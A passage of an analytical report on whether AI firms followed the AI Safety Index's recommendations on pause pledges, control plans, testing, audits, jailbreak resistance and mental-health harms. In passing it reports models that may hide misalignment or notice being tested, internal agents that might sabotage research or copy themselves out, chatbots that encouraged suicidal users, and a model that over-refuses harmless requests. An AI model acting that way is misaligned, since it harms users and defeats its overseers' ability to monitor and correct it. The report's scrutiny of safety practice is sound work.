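Anthropic received no such request, although its executives also make the final decision in most cases. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a model goes ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the board, must approve only when Anthropic's case rests heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. In April 2026, Anthropic also allowed the trust to demand outside reviews of its risk reports. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI differ less on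 this point than FLI's recommendations to them suggest.

### The pause pledges

A pause pledge is a company's promise to stop developing or deploying a model if the company cannot keep the risk acceptable. In December 2024, reviewers complained that no framework was specific enough about when a pause would begin. One reviewer suggested that outside events and expert opinion should also be able to trigger a pause. Since then, companies have weakened their pledges and have not made them more specific.

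Anthropic's change is the best documented. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation on AI governance, describes the original pledge: Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic replaced this pledge in version 3.0 of its policy, on 24 February 2026. It now commits itself to a delay in only two situations, and both concern models that have crossed, or are about to cross, the threshold for automated AI research:

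- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- **All competitors with such models have strong safeguards.** It will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

This leaves out arguably the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in April it clarified that it remains free to do so, but it has not pledged to pause in those cases.

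Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The argument is serious, but Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The change is also in tension with the company's own strategy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer by setting an example that competitors feel pressure to match. A pledge to pause unilaterally was such an example, and one reviewer thought that giving it up had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

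OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, barred further development of a model whose risk remained critical even with safeguards. The April 2025 version still provides for a halt at the critical level, but it lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer's models have already raised the general level of risk. OpenAI must acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep the overall risk of severe harm from rising, and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

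Google DeepMind wrote in its first framework, in May 2024, that it would pause development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model reached a threshold before the protections were ready. Reviewers found that the company has since effectively voided this commitment. Meta promised in its first framework to stop developing any model with critical risk, and reviewers say that it has backslid too, though they explain little about how. They also found that "all the developers" reserve the right not to apply their rules strictly if their competitors do not.

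Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are rated "reversed" because reviewers asked for firmer pause conditions and the companies loosened them. Meta's retreat also deserves criticism, but it was not a response to a recommendation, because Meta had no framework when reviewers made that request. Russell said in July 2026 that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

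### Calls for a joint pause, and Anthropic's delay

The companies began to speak in favour of a joint pause while they weakened their own pledges. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that these calls depend on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. The calls do not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Another reviewer, David Krueger, called the gestures "welcome" but said that chief executives were still not telling people how urgent the risk is.

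In Summer 2026 reviewers asked Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore their pledges. Anthropic revised its policy that same month, on 8 July, but kept the conditions about competitors. The other changes mainly concern its risk reports. For example, Anthropic must now disclose when it has removed material from the public version, but it no longer has to show the complete version to all staff with regular clearance, only to at least 200 employees.

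On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections, according to Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which is narrower than a pause in development. In his essay, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposes laws to limit the speed of AI self-improvement and set the pace of frontier development.

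The delay does not restore the pledge, because Anthropic chose it for one occasion and can end it at any time. Anthropic therefore has not followed the recommendation, although Amodei hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time. But the delay weakens the argument for dropping the pledge, since Anthropic held back without waiting for its competitors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's share price rose on the news. However, the delay is only six weeks, and a longer pause could cost far more.

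It is hard to say whether FLI influenced the decision. Nolan reports mounting criticism of Anthropic from the AI safety community. FLI had added to it with a statement condemning the company for racing towards AI that can improve itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary. Any influence from that statement would be an effect of FLI's campaigning, though, and nothing links the delay to the Index's recommendations.

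### Plans to control AGI

In Summer 2025, reviewers asked every company to publish "a first concrete plan, however imperfect" for controlling the AGI it hopes to build. In Winter 2025, they asked for safeguards with clear triggers and evidence that these work, but said a company could instead make clear that it does not intend to build such systems.

| Existential safety grade | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
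|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | D | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | D- | F | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D | D- | D | D |

Every other company has received an F each time.

The companies have published parts of a plan to control AGI. Google DeepMind's framework now covers models that work against their developers' intentions, including when staff use them inside the company. Meta has added loss of control to its framework, with near-term steps such as better detection of threatening behaviour. OpenAI has called for global institutions that could slow development when needed. These companies at most partly followed the recommendation, since reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three with the best grades. Those three scored above an F because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

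Anthropic has gone furthest, though it too has only partly followed the recommendation. Since February 2026 it has kept a public roadmap of safety goals and graded its own progress against them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one goal in October, almost three months early. The goal was to build an automated system that finds ways around Anthropic's protections against biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. The company also publishes regular risk reports. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out too late for the Summer 2026 grades. It argues step by step that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own.

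The argument depends heavily on Anthropic's models not having such goals. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that they have severe, hidden misalignment that affects everything they do. If they did, it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also acknowledges that it may underestimate the models' covert abilities and how often they notice that they are being tested. The argument is concrete enough for critics to examine, but it is about existing models. A plan for AGI would have to work for systems that are much better at deception.

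Reviewers also doubted the companies' safety methods. One objected to using interpretability research, which tries to read a model's internal workings, as a main safety strategy. The reviewer argued that "detection is not prevention" and that focusing on a model's internals ignores the setting in which people use it. Another criticised the reliance on alignment, meaning training a model to do what people want. Some of the worst harms so far, such as chatbots that encouraged suicidal users, arguably came from models that were too eager to please. Reviewers were also sceptical of monitoring a model's written reasoning, because that text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

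These objections help explain why the best grade was only a D+. Several reviewers also thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were increasing the danger by racing towards AI that improves itself, and one judged Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". By Russell's standard of one in a hundred million, any plan based on current science would probably fail. But the Summer 2025 request was much more modest, and an imperfect plan could have met it. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not try to meet it, and reviewers described their deference to government guidance as "complete passivity". xAI did not follow the recommendation either, and reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

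## Safety tests, independent audits and protection of users

The thresholds in a safety framework are useful only if the company tests its models against them. Reviewers have asked companies to publish their own test results, let outsiders test models freely, let independent auditors check the whole process, and protect users better. Companies have done the most about publishing results and the least about audits.

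### From a company's own tests to an audit

A company first tests its own model for dangerous abilities. For example, OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 three questions about each of 52 laboratory protocols that experts had written down, and compared its answers with those of 12 people with PhDs. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%, according to the Future of Life Institute. Based on this and other tests, OpenAI rated the model's biological and chemical capability as "high" but below "critical".

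Such tests have to draw out everything a model can do. Testers give it tools, more time to reason and several attempts at each task. They also use a version the company has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Otherwise a model may score low because it refuses to answer, and an attacker who gets past the refusals will find it more capable than its score indicated.

In external testing, outside experts run their own tests on a company's model, ideally before its release. They may find dangers the company missed, but they often test for only one or two kinds of risk, and they don't examine the company's records.

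An independent auditor checks whether the company reported its test results accurately, whether its tests could have revealed a danger, and whether its conclusions follow from them. The auditor can also check whether the company followed its own safety framework. These checks require access to data, logs and internal documents that external testers rarely need. A company can therefore publish long test reports and invite several outside testers, and still be the only one to decide whether the results justify a release.

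### Test results in model cards

In Summer 2025, reviewers told xAI, Meta, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek to step up their risk assessments and publish the tests in upcoming model cards.

Meta followed this recommendation. Its report on the Muse Spark model covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, but not manipulation. Meta disclosed that, without safeguards, the model met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It released the model after concluding that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

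xAI partly followed it. Its card for Grok 4.1 gives scores for biology, chemistry, hacking, deception and sycophancy. But xAI did not assign the model a risk level and published nothing on automated AI research, and one reviewer saw "gaping holes". The Future of Life Institute drew its evidence on Grok's dangerous capabilities from three pages of the card, and its evidence on Muse Spark from 56 pages of Meta's report.

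Z.ai and DeepSeek had not followed it by June 2026. Z.ai published one hacking score for its model GLM-5, but presented it as a measure of skill, not risk. It told FLI that it had released the same version that went through its final safety tests, so it apparently has unpublished results. FLI found no published tests of dangerous capabilities for DeepSeek's V4. Both companies release the weights of their best models and cannot take them back if somebody discovers a danger later. China also has no binding national rule that defines how companies should assess such risks.

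| Risk assessment grade | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | F | F | D | D- |
| Z.ai | D+ | F | D+ | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D | F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

Reviewers asked Google DeepMind to publish results for models without safeguards, but the company did not do so. FLI's Summer 2026 evidence includes tests on such versions at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, but not at Google DeepMind. The company switched off safety filters for its outside testers but published only high-level summaries of their findings. It also told FLI that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release, and that the model card did not mention them.

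In Summer 2025, the index recommended that Anthropic explain in its model cards how each test relates to a particular risk. Anthropic partly did so. The card for Claude Opus 4.7 gives reasons for the design of many tests. Eleven experts in biology and chemistry tested the model and found it strong at combining published research but weak at devising new approaches. Anthropic concluded in the card that it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and it kept strong protections in place. In Summer 2026, one reviewer still complained that companies do not discuss how they choose which risks to test.

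Even a well-documented test cannot show how much more dangerous the next model is once every new model passes it. Anthropic acknowledged that the newest models solve nearly all of its capture-the-flag hacking exercises.

Meta probably published a fuller report more because of California's SB 53 than because of the Index. The law requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, and to disclose how much outsiders took part in them.

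### Trials with people

A human uplift trial measures directly whether a model helps people do harm, by comparing how well participants perform a task with and without it. In Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) credited Anthropic with the only human trials of biological risk. In its full Winter 2025 report, FLI counted the lack of a trial in Anthropic's latest round of tests as a deterioration (*2025年冬季全球AI安全指数报告*, 2025, a Chinese site's copy of the report).

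Anthropic then resumed the trials for Claude Opus 4.6. In one, experts with PhDs had to work out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. But Anthropic ran no trials for Opus 4.7. The Future of Life Institute found no trial for any of the nine flagship models it assessed in Summer 2026. One reviewer called the omission "a big threat vector".

The companies' record is slightly better than this finding suggests. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial of whether language models, including the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, help novices with physical laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated the trial and helped to fund it. Google DeepMind also studied manipulation with human participants, and found that the odds of changing people's beliefs were up to 3.6 times as high with Gemini 3.1 Pro as with a method that did not use AI. But that study measured persuasion,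 not how much the model helps somebody build a weapon. Trials of older models also cannot fully replace trials of newer ones, which may give more help.

### External testing

In Winter 2025, reviewers asked Anthropic to involve "uncensored and credibly independent external evaluators". They told Google DeepMind to stop selectively choosing and paying its evaluators. By Summer 2026, four companies had given details of external tests:

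| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Muse Spark |
| Outside organisations named | 1 | At least 5 | At least 3 | 8 |
| Safeguards removed for testers | Not stated | Refusal training and filters | Filters | Refusal training and filters |
| Payment | Not stated | Offered to all | Yes | Not stated |
| Control over pre-release findings | Anthropic reviews and may redact | OpenAI must approve publication | Google DeepMind writes the summary | Not stated |
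| Tests finished before broad internal use | Not stated | No | Not stated | Yes |

Payment is the weaker of the two objections to these arrangements. OpenAI and Google DeepMind say payment never depends on what the testers find, and some of OpenAI's testers decline the money. If companies could not pay, only organisations with government or charitable funding could afford to do the work. But a tester who hopes for another contract may still avoid embarrassing the company.

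Control over publication matters more, because a company can use it to keep a bad result from the public. OpenAI's testers need its approval to publish anything from the period before release, and OpenAI has the final say on what goes into its model card. The arrangement seems to have worked in one earlier case, but readers know this only because the tester chose to disclose it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said OpenAI's review had not led it to change its conclusions or tone.

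Anthropic partly followed its recommendation. Its one named tester, the UK AI Security Institute, is a government body and credibly independent, but Anthropic can still redact what its evaluators publish. Google DeepMind did not follow the recommendation on choosing and paying evaluators, because it still selects and pays them, though it says it checks their independence first. It partly followed an earlier request, from Summer 2025, to be more open about outside tests and invest more in them. It named three testers and told FLI that the longest test lasted two to three weeks, but it did not disclose how much it spends.

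In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute praised Z.ai for letting outside evaluators publish their results without censorship, but in Summer 2026 the company reported that it had commissioned no external tests before release. This does not count as "reversed", because reviewers had praised the practice without asking for more of it.

OpenAI's external tests finished only after many of its staff had begun to use the model. This is a problem if the model could do damage inside the company, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. OpenAI acknowledged to FLI that strong hacking ability could remove an obstacle to both. It monitors its internal coding agents with another AI model that reads their full conversations and reasoning. Monitoring can catch bad behaviour during internal use, but it does not replace testing the model beforehand. In Summer 2026, reviewers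 asked OpenAI to assess these risks before broad internal use. They described OpenAI as the only company to disclose the timing of its tests, but Meta had also done so in its survey answers.

Some companies also pay outsiders who find ways around a model's safeguards. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new method that works across many questions, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that defeated its biological safeguards. Reviewers recommended such a programme to DeepSeek in Winter 2025, but FLI found no such programme there in June 2026. FLI praised Meta's programme for covering catastrophic risks, but according to FLI's own evidence, the programme is restricted to privacy and security.

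### Independent audits

In the first Index, published in December 2024, experts called for outside validation of every company's risk assessments and of its compliance with its safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. Reviewers asked OpenAI for "more and stronger open channels for independent audit" in Winter 2025, and asked Google DeepMind and Meta for audits in Summer 2026.

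No company had followed the recommendation by June 2026, judging by the Index's evidence. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of an independent review of safety tests for any of the nine flagship models. Anthropic had made progress by committing to third-party audits, including checks on whether it follows its own procedures. Reviewers praised this commitment, but one wrote that the company had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint".

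Companies may soon have less choice. Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The law sets out how the audit must work:

- The auditor must have access to experts in the safety of frontier models and must follow generally accepted auditing standards.
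- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee cannot depend on the outcome.
- The developer must hand over all the material that the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published under the law.
- The auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied, and must disclose the methods used and any conflicts of interest.
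- The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

These rules cover only half of what reviewers asked for in December 2024. The auditor has to check whether a company met its legal obligations, which centre on the company's own safety framework, but does not have to judge whether that framework is strict enough or whether the company's tests could detect a danger. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass every year. Vague thresholds make this worse, because an auditor can hardly find that a company broke a rule with no clear meaning.

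The law also allows companies to pay their auditors, an arrangement reviewers objected to in Google DeepMind's external tests. The White House's year-end deadline for hiring auditors may lead to the first audits before 2028. If it does, those audits will much more likely be due to the government than to the Index.

### DeepSeek's jailbreak weakness

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. In Summer 2025, reviewers told DeepSeek to fix its "extreme jailbreak vulnerability" before its next release. Later models still had the problem. The Future of Life Institute collected these results in May 2026:

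| | HarmBench, resistance to jailbreaks (higher is better) | Agent Red Teaming, weakness to attacks on AI agents (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Max (Alibaba) | 0.99 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.94 | 44.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.91 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 68.0 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.80 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.68 | 90.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.47 | 90.9 |

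DeepSeek did not follow the recommendation. V4 may resist jailbreaks better than the model that worried reviewers in 2025, but the Index no longer includes the two robustness tests it used then, so the scores cannot show whether it does. No company can reasonably promise a model that nobody can jailbreak. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested. The institute also found that, for some kinds of request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. DeepSeek could therefore make attacks much harder, as Alibaba's score suggests, though not impossible. But because DeepSeek releases its weights, better safeguards would mainly affect its own service.

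In Winter 2025, reviewers advised Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud to improve their results on safety benchmarks. Alibaba followed this advice. Its model had the best average on one suite of safety tests, and reviewers called its performance "stronger than expected". Z.ai partly followed it. Its GLM 5.1 model had the best score of the eight models tested on AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that it should refuse. But it had by far the lowest score, 0.46, on a test of whether a model balances harmlessness with helpfulness, which suggests that it also refuses many harmless requests.

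### Psychological harm and suicide

In Winter 2025, reviewers told OpenAI to do more to prevent "AI psychosis and suicide" and to behave less adversarially towards alleged victims. They told Google DeepMind to do more to prevent psychological harm and to consider distancing itself from Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters.

In its earlier tests, OpenAI judged a single reply within a fixed dialogue. Since GPT-5.3, it has also used simulated users that respond to what the model writes, to see whether the model's behaviour gets worse over a long conversation. These tests cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and OpenAI publishes the results in its model cards. It also consults a council of experts on well-being and has set aside $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health.

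The lawsuits against OpenAI allege failures that such tests are meant to catch. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, allege that ChatGPT contributed to his death and that OpenAI had deliberately removed safety protocols in the preceding months. A Texas couple allege that ChatGPT told their 19-year-old son that a combination of drugs was safe, and that he died of an overdose. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. It also said that it has since replaced the version involved and that it developed the new version's safeguards with clinicians.

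OpenAI's attitude to alleged victims is harder to assess. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologised after a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which eight people died. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police. The company responded differently to a shooting at Florida State University. The state's attorney general says ChatGPT gave the attacker significant advice, but an OpenAI spokesperson said it was "not responsible for this terrible crime". OpenAI partly followed the recommendation. Its new tests are a real effort, but its treatment of alleged victims shows no consistent change.

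The Index was probably not the main cause. The press was already covering the Raine case in August 2025, more than three months before reviewers gave this advice. However, OpenAI described its mental-health work in an optional comment box at the end of FLI's survey, which suggests it wanted reviewers to know about this work.

On the evidence in the Index, Google DeepMind had not followed FLI's recommendation by June 2026. Character.AI and Google settled five lawsuits in 2026, including one brought by the mother of Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide at 14. She had called Google a "co-creator" of the chatbot because it contributed money, staff and technology. Google answered that Character.AI is a separate company that designed and managed its own models. This is more a legal defence than a sign that Google has distanced itself further from Character.AI, and it does not help Google in a case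 about its own chatbot. In March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google, alleging that Gemini had simulated a romantic relationship with his son Jonathan, 36, and driven him to suicide. Google responded that Gemini had identified itself as an AI and referred Jonathan to a crisis hotline many times. Google also said that it builds its safeguards with mental health professionals, but FLI recorded no new measure since the recommendation.

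Reviewers criticised some harms without making recommendations about them. xAI received an F for current harms after its image generator produced sexualised pictures of real people, including children. xAI first blamed users and later restricted the tool on X, but journalists found that its separate app still produced such images. None of the three recommendations to xAI in Summer 2026 mentions the problem. Anthropic, however, received a new recommendation that summer to establish stronger safeguards for military use, after press reports linked its model Claude to a deadly strike on a school in Iran. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied the link.
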